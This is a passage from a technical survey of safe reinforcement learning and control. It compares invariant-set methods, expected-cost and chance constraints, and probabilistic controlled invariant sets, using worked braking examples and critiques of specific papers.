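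Exploration can stop if the assumed bound on how quickly braking changes with position is too loose. Suppose the agent measures braking of 10 m/s² at 30 m and knows that, at the same speed, braking changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre. Braking at 22 m must then be at least 9.2 m/s². If the assumed limit is instead 0.3 m/s² per metre, the agent can conclude only that braking there is at least 7.6 m/s², which doesn't help if it already knew that braking was at least 8 m/s².

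Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), repeats two steps:

1. Compute the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Collect data throughout the zone and remove every next state that the data or the Lipschitz bound rules out. The result is the least uncertain model for that zone.

For the first step, SEE uses the constraint decay function with the worst next state that the model allows. A pair whose state violates the constraint has the value 1. For every other pair,

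$$G(x, u) = \gamma \max_{x' \in \hat{f}(x, u)} G_{\min}(x'),$$

where $G_{\min}(x')$ is the lowest value of $G$ that any action achieves at $x'$. These conditions have a unique solution, which is zero exactly on the largest feasible zone.

Each round can only remove possible next states, so a feasible zone stays feasible and the zones never shrink. If there are finitely many states and actions, the process stops after finitely many rounds. It stops at an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest feasible one for the model and the model is the least uncertain one for that zone.

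There may be more than one equilibrium. The largest zone under the true dynamics is always part of an equilibrium, because an agent with data from that whole zone would know that it is feasible. SEE starts from its initial model and reaches the smallest equilibrium. An agent that takes no risks cannot go further, since it would have to enter a larger zone before it had the data to justify doing so.

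These results assume the algorithm removes exactly the impossible next states, which amounts to solving a clique problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The practical version removes a next state only if it conflicts with all the remaining possibilities at some other pair. This never removes the true next state if the assumptions hold, but it may leave the model more uncertain than necessary. The theory also assumes the agent can start in any state of the zone, which many real systems do not allow.

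Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three small simulated tasks with finitely many states and actions:

| Task | State variables | Rounds | Share of the true largest zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 10 | 95.78% |

They report no constraint violations. For the pendulum, they could not tell whether safe exploration had reached its limit or the approximate removal step had stopped it early.

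The results depend strongly on prior knowledge. The double integrator's true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. SEE still found the whole zone with an assumed value of 1.90, but only 1.08% of it with 2.00. In the first two tasks, SEE also started with an exact model near the resting state. Without that knowledge, it found 0.04% of the double integrator's zone. The initial models consisted of balls around the true next states, so they were well calibrated by construction. The experiments therefore tested exploration only under correct assumptions.

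### Training with an invariant set

A designer who has a safe set can use it in different parts of training. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) uses it to choose rewards and starting states. Tabas and Zhang build it into the last layer of the policy network. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) restricts the learner to controllers that should each keep the state in a safe set. Yun and colleagues train a backup policy and use its simulated trajectories in place of a precomputed set.

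| Method | Knowledge it assumes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | A model, a disturbance bound and an invariant set | The state stays in the set if a supervisor checks every action and always has a safe replacement |
| Tabas and Zhang | A linear model with bounded errors and a robust control-invariant polytope | Every action keeps the state in the polytope, even during training |
| Tsai and colleagues | A quadcopter model and a table of stabilising controllers | Claimed for every policy that switches between the controllers |
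| Yun and colleagues | An exact deterministic model and a small safe set with its controller | Any task policy is safe from states where the backup policy works |

Bo and colleagues controlled a simulated chemical reactor by changing the temperature of its coolant. The two state variables were the reactant's concentration and the reactor's temperature, which had to stay between 345 and 355 K. During training, the learner received 10,000 points if the next state was in the largest control-invariant set and lost 1,000 otherwise. Every run started inside the set, and if the learner left it, it returned to the previous state to try again.

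After 10,000 training episodes, policies trained with the set left it in 8.42% of test episodes on average, with rates ranging from 0.02% to 13.90% across training runs. Policies trained without the set left it in 34.30% of test episodes after the same amount of training, and in 14.58% after 50,000 episodes. Using the set made learning faster but did not make the policies safe.

The guarantee comes from the supervisor, which predicts the next state before applying an action. If the state would leave the set, the supervisor immediately retrains the policy, or uses a stored safe action if retraining takes too long. For a disturbed reactor, Bo and colleagues used a smaller, robust set and had the supervisor search for the worst disturbance at every step. None of the 10,000 test runs left the set, compared with 28 runs when the supervisor did not account for the disturbance. The simulation drew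 disturbances at random, so the worst ones may have been rare, and the low number of failures does not show that the check is unnecessary.

Tabas and Zhang avoid a separate correction step. Every state in a polytope is a weighted average of the polytope's corners. If each corner has a safe action, averaging those actions with the same weights gives a safe action for the state, because the model is linear. The network therefore outputs weights, and a final layer adjusts them so that the weighted average of the corners equals the current state.

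In the interval example with $\bar{w} = 0.2$, the only safe actions at the corners 0.8 and −0.8 are −1 and 1, respectively. The state 0.4 is a weighted average of these corners, with weights 0.75 and 0.25, so the layer returns $0.75(-1) + 0.25(1) = -0.5$. Every action from −1 to −0.2 is also safe at this state, but the layer leaves the learner no choice. A smaller set would have more safe actions at its corners, which would give the learner more freedom.

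Tabas and Zhang report that the layer left enough choice in their test, which used one generator connected to a large power grid. Their policy stayed safe throughout training in 20 trials. A network trained with a penalty for violations kept violating the constraints during training and testing.

Tsai and colleagues use reinforcement learning to choose from a table of feedback controllers for a hovering quadcopter. If every controller keeps the state in the same set, even random choices are safe, and learning only affects performance. Neither the learned policy nor random choice violated a constraint in 40 simulated flights each. The average reward was −1,872.67 for the learned policy and −2,352.84 for random choice.

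However, the proof is incomplete because it gives each controller its own invariant ellipsoid and does not show that one set is invariant under all of them. Switching between controllers can be unsafe even when each is stable on its own. Suppose one controller moves the state from $(x, y)$ to $(2y, 0)$ and another moves it to $(0, 2x)$. Either one alone brings the state to zero within two steps, but alternating between them takes $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$, then $(0, 4)$, then $(8, 0)$, and the state keeps doubling. The random policy switched controllers at almost every step without a violation, which is encouraging, but 40 safe flights show only that the failure rate is below about 7% at 95% confidence.

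Yun and colleagues first train the backup policy to reach a small safe set as quickly as possible without violating the constraint. They then train the task policy with a safety filter as its last layer, so the policy learns to perform well under the filter's corrections.

In the main test, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables had to follow a vertical loop that rose above a 3 m ceiling. The quadrotor stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes, with a typical position error of 0.59 m. With a hand-designed backup policy, it was just as safe, but the error was 1.34 m. Removing the filter after training made every episode unsafe. Adding the filter only after training restored safety but made tracking 41–45% worse.

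For a unicycle with three state variables, Yun and colleagues could also compute the maximal feasible region. In a separate test with a longer backup horizon, the learned set covered 98.18% of that region on one cross-section. The ten-dimensional result is impressive for a method with a proof, but the proof does not allow for model error, and they leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

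### What happens if the error bound is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the real system behaving as assumed, so one can object that they only move the risk from the policy to the error bound. If the designer of the example car allows for braking as weak as 8 m/s² but ice reduces it to 5 m/s², the robust set does not prevent a car that starts braking 26 m from the obstacle from hitting it at 12 m/s.

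However, Tabas and Zhang, like Yun and colleagues, point out that guaranteeing safety requires some knowledge of the system. An agent that knows nothing about its brakes cannot rule out that its first attempt to stop will fail. The objection is therefore a reason to examine the bound, but not to prefer a method without assumptions, which could give no guarantee.

Yang and colleagues reply that a wrong model can still be safe if it is pessimistic enough. The true next state may lie outside the predicted set, as long as it is no more dangerous than the worst state inside. If the designer assumes braking between 8 and 9 m/s² and the brakes deliver 10, the prediction is wrong but the car is safe. The guarantee therefore tolerates more model error, but checking the condition everywhere in advance would require knowing the true dynamics.

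For a robot with known mechanics, an engineer can bound the model error by choosing ranges for uncertain quantities such as mass and friction. For less familiar systems, the engineer can fit a statistical model to recorded data and derive the bound from its uncertainty estimates, but that bound holds only with high probability.

The Lipschitz constant is harder to justify. Yang and colleagues propose estimating it by fitting a distribution to the steepest changes in recorded data. Without measurement noise, those changes never exceed the true constant, so the fit must extrapolate beyond them. They also advise starting with a high value and lowering it until the algorithm finds a reasonable zone, but never going below the true constant. An engineer who does not know the true constant cannot tell when to stop, and may be tempted to continue because a small reduction can greatly enlarge the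 zone. For the double integrator, lowering the value from 2.00 to 1.90 increases the zone from about 1% to 100% of its maximum.

The safety guarantee holds only if the assumed bound does, but a bound is often easier to test than safety itself because it concerns single steps. To test an assumed minimum braking of 8 m/s², an engineer can measure braking on an empty road, and one lower measurement refutes the assumption without a crash. Testing cannot prove the bound for conditions that nobody has measured. A safe explorer has no data from outside its zone, but it relies on the bound there to decide whether to expand the zone.

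## Constraints on expected cost and on probability

A robust control-invariant set makes the same allowance for weak brakes whether they occur in every run or in one run in a million. Suppose the designer of the example car knows that the brakes deliver 10 m/s² in 99% of runs, and only 8 m/s² for the whole run in the other 1%. At 20 m/s, the robust set still begins at 26 m. A designer who accepts a collision in 1% of runs needs only 21 m, because full braking from there stops the car in time whenever the brakes work properly. Much of safe RL limits risk in this way instead of ruling it out, but the guarantee depends on what the constraint averages over.

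### Four constraints and their averages

As before, let $c(x)$ be 1 if the state $x$ violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. Over the $n$ steps that follow a starting state $x_0$, papers use four main kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Requirement | What the average covers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \gamma^t c(x_t)\right] \le b$ | Starting states, trajectories and time steps |
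| Pointwise chance constraint | $P(h(x_t) \le 0) \ge 1 - \delta$ for each $t$ | Starting states and trajectories, at one time step |
| Joint chance constraint | $P(h(x_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t) \ge 1 - \delta$ | Starting states and trajectories, where a single violation makes the whole trajectory unsafe |
| Almost-sure constraint | $P(h(x_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t) = 1$ | Nothing, apart from events of probability zero |

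An MDP with a limit $b$ on expected cost is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the CMDP as the usual model of safe RL. The cost can count violations or measure something else, such as energy use. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists more than twenty algorithms for expected-cost constraints and four for joint chance constraints.

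The main reason for this imbalance is that expected cost is convenient to work with. It has the same form as the return, so the same methods can estimate both. Lu and Yi (2026) point out in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear program if the transition probabilities are known.

### Equal costs, different risks

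Suppose the budget is one violation per 100-step episode, without discounting. Policy A violates the constraint once in every episode, at a random step. Policy B violates it at all 100 steps in 1% of episodes and never in the others. Policy C violates it at each step with probability 1%, independently.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected violations per episode | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a violation at any given step | 1% | 1% | 1% |
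| Probability that the whole episode is safe | 0% | 99% | 36.6% |
| Probability of more than ten violations | 0% | 1% | almost 0% |

All three policies meet the budget and a pointwise chance constraint of 99%, but only B meets a joint chance constraint of 99%. Under C, the whole episode is safe with probability $0.99^{100}$. A and B give the lowest and highest possible values of this probability. It cannot exceed 99%, because the whole episode cannot be safe more often than a single step is. A reaches the minimum by spreading its violations so that no two fall in the same episode.

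If a violation is a collision, A is useless, since it crashes in every episode. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to CMDPs in general: they can accept a policy that violates the constraint in every trajectory. If a violation is a minute in which a room is slightly too warm, A may be the best of the three, and B's rare bad episodes are the problem. Lu and Yi address this second case with a chance constraint on the total cost of a trajectory,

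$$P\left(\sum_t \gamma^t c(x_t) \le d\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.5\%$, this constraint accepts A and C and rejects B.

### From an expected count to a probability

Let $M$ be the number of violations in an episode. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and here it gives

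$$P(M \ge 1) \le \sum_{t=1}^{n} P(h(x_t) > 0) = \mathbb{E}[M].$$

Markov's inequality gives the same result. The number of violations $M$ is at least 1 in every episode with a violation and 0 in all others, so its average is at least the share of episodes with a violation. If the expected number of violations is at most $\delta$, an episode therefore has no violations with probability at least $1 - \delta$, as the joint chance constraint requires.

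The reverse is false because an episode can contain up to $n$ violations, so a joint constraint only ensures that $\mathbb{E}[M] \le n\delta$. Policy B reaches this bound. It is safe in 99% of episodes, but its expected number of violations is 1, which is 100 times the limit of 0.01 that the union bound would require.

A designer who wants 99% safety over 100 steps can also use the union bound to set a pointwise constraint, which then requires 99.99% safety at every step. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, object that for long missions this practically turns the pointwise constraint into a hard one, which they attribute to ignoring correlation over time. If violations are independent, however, the bound is nearly exact, since 99.98995% per step would be enough. The bound is too strict when violations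 cluster, as B's do.

Once the car has passed the obstacle, it stays past it, so every later step is also a violation. If it crashes at step 20 in 1% of episodes, the expected number of violations over 100 steps is 0.81. For the car, the designer can assign a cost only to the first violation, which makes the expected cost equal to the probability of a crash. In general, this requires adding a binary variable to the state that records whether a violation has already occurred. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to write a joint chance constraint as a CMDP.

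Discounting weakens the link between the number of violations and the probability of a violation, because later violations add less to the cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how much the safety guarantee weakens when the designer discounts both the violations and the budget. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an intended risk of 1%, the guaranteed upper limit on risk is 1.7% over 100 steps and 30% over 500 steps. A stricter budget can restore the intended guarantee for any finite number of steps.

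### A budget of zero

If $b = 0$, the constrained quantity must have an average of zero, and since it is never negative, it must be zero with probability 1. Discounting does not change this, because every weight $\gamma^t$ is positive. Setting $\delta = 0$ in either chance constraint has the same effect, so all four constraints in the table are equivalent when no violations are allowed.

Suppose a system has finitely many states and disturbances, and a policy satisfies the constraint over an infinite horizon with probability 1. Then the states that the system reaches with positive probability under that policy form a robust control-invariant set for the disturbances that have positive probability. The car whose brakes are weak in 1% of runs therefore needs 26 m again.

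A zero budget is hard to use in practice. If a disturbance has no upper bound, as with normally distributed noise, no policy may be able to meet the budget. Tests cannot confirm that a policy meets it either, since safe episodes only put an upper limit on the risk. Gu and colleagues also warn that a zero budget can lead to poor rewards.

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, study almost-sure constraints because safety on average is not enough for systems such as a Mars rover. They also cover budgets that every trajectory must respect. The agent tracks its remaining budget and at each step may take only actions that cost no more than that. With the remaining budget as part of the state, the agent can again reach a state where it has not yet violated the constraint but cannot avoid doing so. This happens, for example, if the remaining budget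 is 0.1 and every action costs 0.5.

Their algorithm, MASE, avoids such situations with an emergency stop that returns the system to its starting state. The agent triggers the stop when it finds no action that it can confirm as safe, and a penalty then discourages the action that led to that state. The emergency stop serves the same purpose as an invariant set, but a car at 15 m and 20 m/s has no such stop.

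### What a small risk buys

If the brakes are weak for the whole run in 1% of runs, the required distance is 21 m under a limit of 1% or more and 26 m under any stricter limit.

Suppose instead that the brakes are weak at each step with probability 1%, independently of the other steps. From 21 m the car has no margin, so a single weak step among the twenty causes a collision, and the risk is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. Starting from 22 m now reduces the risk to at most about 0.1%, because a collision then requires at least three weak steps. The robust set still requires 26 m, because it must allow for weak brakes at all 25 steps that the car then takes to stop, even though the probability of this is $10^{-50}$.

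The best argument for probabilistic constraints is that worst-case guarantees can be too conservative. Four extra metres to guard against something that will never happen are a drawback, and for the earlier interval system a slightly more cautious bound left no safe states at all. Wang and Gros likewise argue that in stochastic control, guaranteeing absolute safety leads to very conservative policies, or to none if the uncertainty is unbounded. Operators also often want to know a limit on the risk of a whole mission.

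In return, the designer has to know the probabilities, including how weak braking at one step depends on weak braking at others. Both versions of the car have a 1% chance of weak brakes at any given step. A designer who assumed independence and chose 22 m would expect a risk of 0.1%, but the risk would be 1% if the brakes were weak for whole runs.

### Sets of policies and sets of states

A control-invariant set is a set of states, but the feasible set of a CMDP is a set of policies, because each constraint applies to a policy's cost averaged over the starting states. Gu and colleagues define this feasible set as all policies whose expected costs stay within their bounds.

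A policy can satisfy a constraint on average and still always fail from some states. Suppose the car has reliable brakes and starts at 20 m/s, from 30 m in 99% of episodes and from 25 m in the other 1%. A policy that brakes at a constant 7 m/s² needs 29.6 m to stop, so it always stops in time from 30 m and always crashes from 25 m, although full braking would have needed only 21 m. This policy satisfies a joint chance constraint of 99%. It also earns more reward than full braking, so training can favor it.

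One could impose the constraint separately on every starting state, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* does with expected cost. This gives a set of states for each policy, but with a positive tolerance the system may leave that set. For example, the car at 21 m, whose brakes are weak in 1% of runs, has a 1% risk of crashing under full braking. After one step its speed is either 19 m/s, which means that the brakes are good and the risk is zero, or 19.2 m/s, which means that they are weak and a crash is certain. In the second case the car has left the set of states with a risk of at most 1%, even though the policy applied full braking as intended.

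The risk is still 1% on average over the two cases. Wang and Gros prove more generally that if a policy completes a mission safely with probability $S$, the probability of completing the rest safely stays at $S$ on average, counting runs that have already failed as zero. This guarantee applies to the collection of runs and does not limit the remaining risk in any particular state along the way, whereas a robust control-invariant set gives the same guarantee in each state the system reaches.

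### Checking the risk again at every step

An MPC controller plans again at each step, so it seems natural to impose the chance constraint each time. This has two problems.

The first is that the risks add up. Suppose a controller can take a shortcut at any step, with a 1% risk of an immediate violation. It plans to take the shortcut now and drive carefully afterwards, so the plan's total risk is 1%. At the next step, it makes the same plan again. Every plan satisfies a 99% joint chance constraint, but the controller takes the shortcut at every step and has only a 36.6% chance of getting through 100 steps safely.

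The second problem is that planning may have no solution at the next step. At 21 m the car satisfies a 99% constraint, but if its brakes then turn out to be weak, no action satisfies the constraint from the new state. A terminal set prevents this only if it also covers the unlucky outcomes, which brings back the robust requirement.

Wang and Gros solve both problems for missions of fixed length by changing what the controller must achieve. Before it replans, it computes the probability that the old policy would complete the mission safely from the current state. The new policy must do at least as well, or at least a fixed fraction $\gamma_k \le 1$ as well. The old policy always satisfies this requirement, so the problem always has a solution. If the first plan has safety probability $S_0$, the whole mission is safe with probability at least

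$$S_0\,\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_{N-1}.$$

With all $\gamma_k = 1$, the driver of the shortcut car can take the 1% risk only once. After the car survives the first shortcut, the old plan has no remaining risk, so the new plan may not have any either. For the car with weak brakes, the required probability of success drops to zero because the old policy has no chance of success. The problem then has a solution, but only because the constraint no longer guarantees any safety in that run.

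For linear systems, *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback (2018)* instead imposes its constraints on a nominal state, which the controller predicts without disturbances and carries forward from one plan to the next. The measured state affects only the cost. Disturbances don't affect the nominal state, so the shifted plan is feasible again, as in the deterministic case, and the chance constraints hold for probabilities evaluated at the start of the run. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems (2025)* uses a similar argument for joint constraints and tightens them before the run, so this adds no online computation.

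### Policies that choose to fail

A learner that may fail in 1% of episodes can use this allowance to reduce its control effort. Suppose the car has reliable brakes and always starts at 21 m and 20 m/s, and full braking incurs a penalty of 2,000. A policy that randomly chooses at the start of each episode to coast into the obstacle with probability 1%, and brakes fully in the rest, has an average penalty of 1,980. It satisfies the 99% constraint and earns more reward than the policy that never crashes.

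Schmid and colleagues study this behaviour, which earlier papers had also reported. In their smallest example, the controller makes one decision. Doing nothing has zero cost but is always unsafe, while acting has a cost of 1 and is safe half of the time. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost acts only half of the time and is safe exactly 25% of the time. Acting every time would raise this to 50%, and each safe run would still have a cost of 1.

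They consider it acceptable to count the cost of unsafe trajectories if violations are reversible, as when a building is at 26 °C instead of 23 °C on a summer day. But it makes no sense for an airline to count the fuel saved by a crashed aircraft, so they minimise only the cost of safe trajectories. In the small example, acting every time is then also optimal. The controller has to track the cost so far as an additional state variable, which turns the problem into a CMDP that dynamic programming can solve.

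In a simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with probability 60%. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes gave up, and its successful deliveries had an average cost of 21.8. The new objective lowered that average to 19.7, though failed runs may have a higher cost. This change removes the incentive to fail, but the robot still fails 40% of the time, as the constraint allows.

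### What the algorithms guarantee

A learner usually improves a policy by following gradients, but for a long time nobody had a convenient gradient for the probability that a whole trajectory is safe. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana et al., 2019) replaced this probability with the expected share of time that the system spends in safe states. That share is a sum over time steps, so standard methods apply. By the union bound, a share of at least $1 - \delta/n$ guarantees that all $n$ steps are safe with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For example, an expected share of 99.99% guarantees a 99% probability of staying safe for 100 steps. For tasks without an end, the paper used discounting, and the guarantee then holds only up to a time the designer chooses in advance.

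Chen and colleagues bound what this replacement costs. The lost return is at most about $\lambda\delta$, where $\lambda$ measures how much return the learner would gain per unit if the stricter constraint were relaxed. The bound assumes that the policy class can represent every policy. They also worked with the probability directly, using a gradient from their own earlier work:

$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}} \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t \mid x_t)\right].$$

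Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise. The update makes actions from safe episodes more likely. A learner can estimate the update from episodes alone, but one bit per episode gives little information about which action made an episode unsafe.

*Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning (2026)* makes more use of each simulated run. It gives every run a score that is positive if the run violates the constraint, sorts the scores and requires the appropriate quantile to be at most zero. With 1,000 runs and a 1% limit, at most ten runs may violate the constraint. This method needs no assumption about the distribution of the disturbances, but the quantile is still an estimate, and a policy with a true risk of 1.5% would pass the 1,000-run test about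 12% of the time.

Lu and Yi prove a stronger result for systems with finitely many states and actions. Their method estimates the transition probabilities from samples. It then bounds the probability of exceeding the cost budget $d$ from each combination of state, remaining budget and time, assuming the worst transition probabilities that the data allow. The same samples work for every candidate policy, including one that the learner chooses after seeing the data. With high probability, the resulting policy satisfies the chance constraint and earns almost as much reward as the best policy that satisfies it with a margin $\rho$.

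The number of samples grows with $1/\rho^2$, and the paper shows that no method can avoid this. Its method needs a simulator that can sample the next state from any state and action, including dangerous ones. It also needs a planner that solves the constrained problem, and the paper does not claim that such a planner can run in reasonable time.

Mestres and colleagues deal with safety during training. Let $G(\theta)$ be the amount by which a policy exceeds its constraint, for instance its probability of a violation minus $\delta$. At each update, their algorithm RSGF-RL picks the direction closest to the one that improves the reward most, among those that keep $G$ under control. With exact estimates and a small enough step size $s$, this gives

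$$G(\theta_{k+1}) \le (1 - \alpha s)\,G(\theta_k).$$

This applies the barrier inequality to the policy's parameters instead of the system's state. A policy still counts as safe if its average risk is within a limit. The set of safe policies is forward invariant under training, so a learner that starts with a safe policy never has an unsafe one.

When $G$ is estimated from a finite number of episodes, it can exceed zero by an amount that depends on the bias of the estimates and on sampling error. This bound holds over all updates with high probability. If the first policy is unsafe, the excess shrinks geometrically towards the same level. The paper's formula requires about 226,000 episodes per update to estimate the violation probability to within one percentage point throughout 1,000 updates with 95% confidence. The number of episodes required for the gradient estimate grows with the number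 of parameters.

RSGF-RL was tested on a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk, squat and crawl, and on a small Crazyflie drone that had to fly between moving obstacles. In simulation, it had far fewer episodes with violations than PPO, a standard RL algorithm without constraints, and earned similar rewards. On the squatting task it was also safer than CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. PPO with a penalty for violations did about as well once the penalty had the right size, which differed from task to task. The trained policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles.

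These results support the algorithm more than the probabilistic guarantee. The one-bit constraint tended to stall learning, so Mestres and colleagues trained the robots on a smoothed, discounted count of violations instead. They also acknowledge that the experiments did not meet the theory's conditions on step size and number of episodes, and that they have no tight bounds on the bias of their estimates. The low violation rates are therefore measurements on particular tasks, and they would have to be measured again for a new robot.

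## Sets that are invariant with a given probability

From every state in a probabilistic controlled invariant set, some policy keeps the system in the set with at least a stated probability. Like a control-invariant set, it gives a guarantee for every state in it, but like a joint chance constraint, it accepts a small risk of failure. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) defines such sets for a broad class of random systems and shows how to compute them.

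### The probability of staying

Let $T(y \mid x, u)$ be the probability that action $u$ leads from state $x$ to state $y$. For a set $Q$, let $V_N(x)$ be the highest probability with which any policy keeps the system in $Q$ for the next $N$ steps. It is zero outside $Q$. For $x$ in $Q$, it follows from the recursion

$$V_0(x) = 1, \qquad V_{k+1}(x) = \max_u \sum_{y \in Q} T(y \mid x, u)\, V_k(y).$$

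To stay in $Q$ for $k+1$ steps, the system must land in $Q$ on the first step and then stay there for $k$ more. With continuous states, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose a system has two safe states. State 2 is permanently safe. In state 1, action $a$ keeps the system where it is with probability 0.99, and action $b$ takes it to state 2 with probability 0.9. Both actions otherwise lead to failure. Starting from state 1, the probabilities of staying in $\{1, 2\}$ are:

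| Steps | 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 100 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat $a$ | 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.366 | 0 |
| Take $b$ at once | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Taking $b$ at once is always better than taking $a$ a few times first, so $V_N(1)$ is the larger number in each column. The best action changes from $a$ to $b$ when the horizon reaches eleven steps. A controller that plans ten steps ahead and replans at every step therefore always chooses $a$, and it eventually fails with probability 1. This is the same problem as that of the car that brakes too late because its horizon is too short.

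Gao and colleagues call $Q$ an $N$-step probabilistic controlled invariant set with probability $p$ if $V_N(x) \ge p$ for every $x$ in $Q$. The infinite-horizon version requires some policy to keep the system in $Q$ forever with probability at least $p$. The set $\{1, 2\}$ is invariant with probability 0.904 over ten steps and 0.9 over an infinite horizon. The set $\{1\}$ is also invariant with probability 0.904 over ten steps, but with probability zero over an infinite horizon.

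An $N$-step guarantee can be repeated, because a system that has stayed in $Q$ for $N$ steps is still in $Q$. After $m$ repetitions, the guaranteed probability of staying in $Q$ for all $mN$ steps is $p^m$.

### Staying in the set and satisfying the constraint

The maximal probabilistic safe set, an older notion, contains every state from which some policy satisfies the constraint with probability at least $p$. The system may leave this set as long as it stays in the constraint set.

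We can add two more states to the example. State 3 leads to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 4 with probability 0.2. State 4 leads to state 2 or to failure, each with probability 0.5. From state 3, the system satisfies the constraint forever with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. If the constraint set is $\{2, 3, 4\}$ and $p = 0.9$, the maximal probabilistic safe set is $\{2, 3\}$. But from state 3 the system stays in $\{2, 3\}$ with probability only 0.8, so this set is not invariant with probability 0.9.

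Gao and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation on the states that remain. The first pass deletes state 4, the second deletes state 3, and the third deletes nothing, leaving $\{2\}$. With finitely many states and actions, this procedure always ends with the largest set that is invariant with probability $p$. A largest set exists because unions of such sets are also invariant with probability $p$. Intersections of such sets may not be invariant with probability $p$, as with ordinary control invariance.

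The stricter definition excludes state 3, even though that state meets a 90% constraint. In return, the guarantee holds again in every state the system visits before leaving the set. By contrast, a system that starts in the maximal probabilistic safe set may pass through state 4, where its chance of staying safe has dropped to 50%.

Other papers use "probabilistic invariance" for weaker properties. In some work on stochastic MPC, the next state only has to be in the set with probability $p$. Other definitions apply to each time separately, so the system may leave the set and return. For example, *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints* (2026) defines a probabilistic ultimate bound as a set that, after some finite time, contains the state with at least a given probability at each later step.

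We can compare the definitions using two systems. In the first, the state is in the set with probability 99% at every step, independently of the past. In the second, only action $a$ is available in state 1, so once the system leaves, it never returns.

| Probability of being in the set | Independent steps | No return |
|---|---|---|
| At the next step | 99% | 99% |
| At step 100 | 99% | 36.6% |
| At all of the first 100 steps | 36.6% | 36.6% |

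A high probability of being in the set at each time does not guarantee a high probability of staying in it from every state in the set. For example, if $x' = 0.9x + w$ with normally distributed noise $w$, some interval centered at zero contains the state 99% of the time in the long run. From the edge of this interval, the probability that the next state is inside is only about 72%.

### Why a set needs an invariant core

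The set $\{1, 2\}$ has a positive infinite-horizon probability only because it contains $\{2\}$, which the system never leaves. Gao and colleagues show more generally that if $Q$ is invariant with some probability $p > 0$ over an infinite horizon, then, under conditions discussed below, it contains a nonempty core $Q_f$ in which some policy keeps the system with probability 1. This core is a robust control-invariant set for the disturbances that can occur.

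To prove this, let $\theta$ be the highest infinite-horizon probability of any state in $Q$, and let $Q_f$ be the set of states that attain it. Under the best action from a state in $Q_f$, $\theta$ is the average of the probabilities at the possible next states, with failure counting as zero. None of these probabilities exceeds $\theta$, so the average can equal $\theta$ only if every possible next state has probability $\theta$. The best action therefore keeps the system in $Q_f$ with probability 1 at every step, so $\theta = 1$.

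The argument holds only if some state attains the highest probability. This is true if $Q$ is finite, or if $Q$ and the set of actions are compact and the distribution of the next state depends continuously on the current state and action. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) proves that under continuity conditions of this kind, a compact set has a largest, possibly empty, subset in which a policy can keep the system with probability 1.

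Gao and colleagues state their theorem with only a compactness condition on the actions, which is not enough. A counterexample is a system that counts upwards from 1 and fails with probability $1/(n+1)^2$ at each step from $n$ to $n+1$. From $n$, it survives forever with probability $n/(n+1)$. The set of all positive whole numbers is therefore invariant with probability 0.5, but it has no core, because the survival probability approaches 1 as $n$ grows without reaching it at any state.

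In a finite set, a system that never leaves it reaches the core with probability 1, so the infinite-horizon probability is the highest probability of reaching the core before failing.

A core does not by itself make the rest of the set safe. Without action $b$, the set $\{1, 2\}$ still contains $\{2\}$, but state 1 can never reach it. Gao and colleagues give a sufficient test. Each state outside the core must have an action with

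$$T(Q_f \mid x, u) + p\,T(Q \setminus Q_f \mid x, u) \ge p,$$

where $T(A \mid x, u)$ is the probability that the next state is in $A$. For state 1 and $p = 0.9$, action $b$ gives exactly 0.9 and passes, while action $a$ gives $0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891$ and fails.

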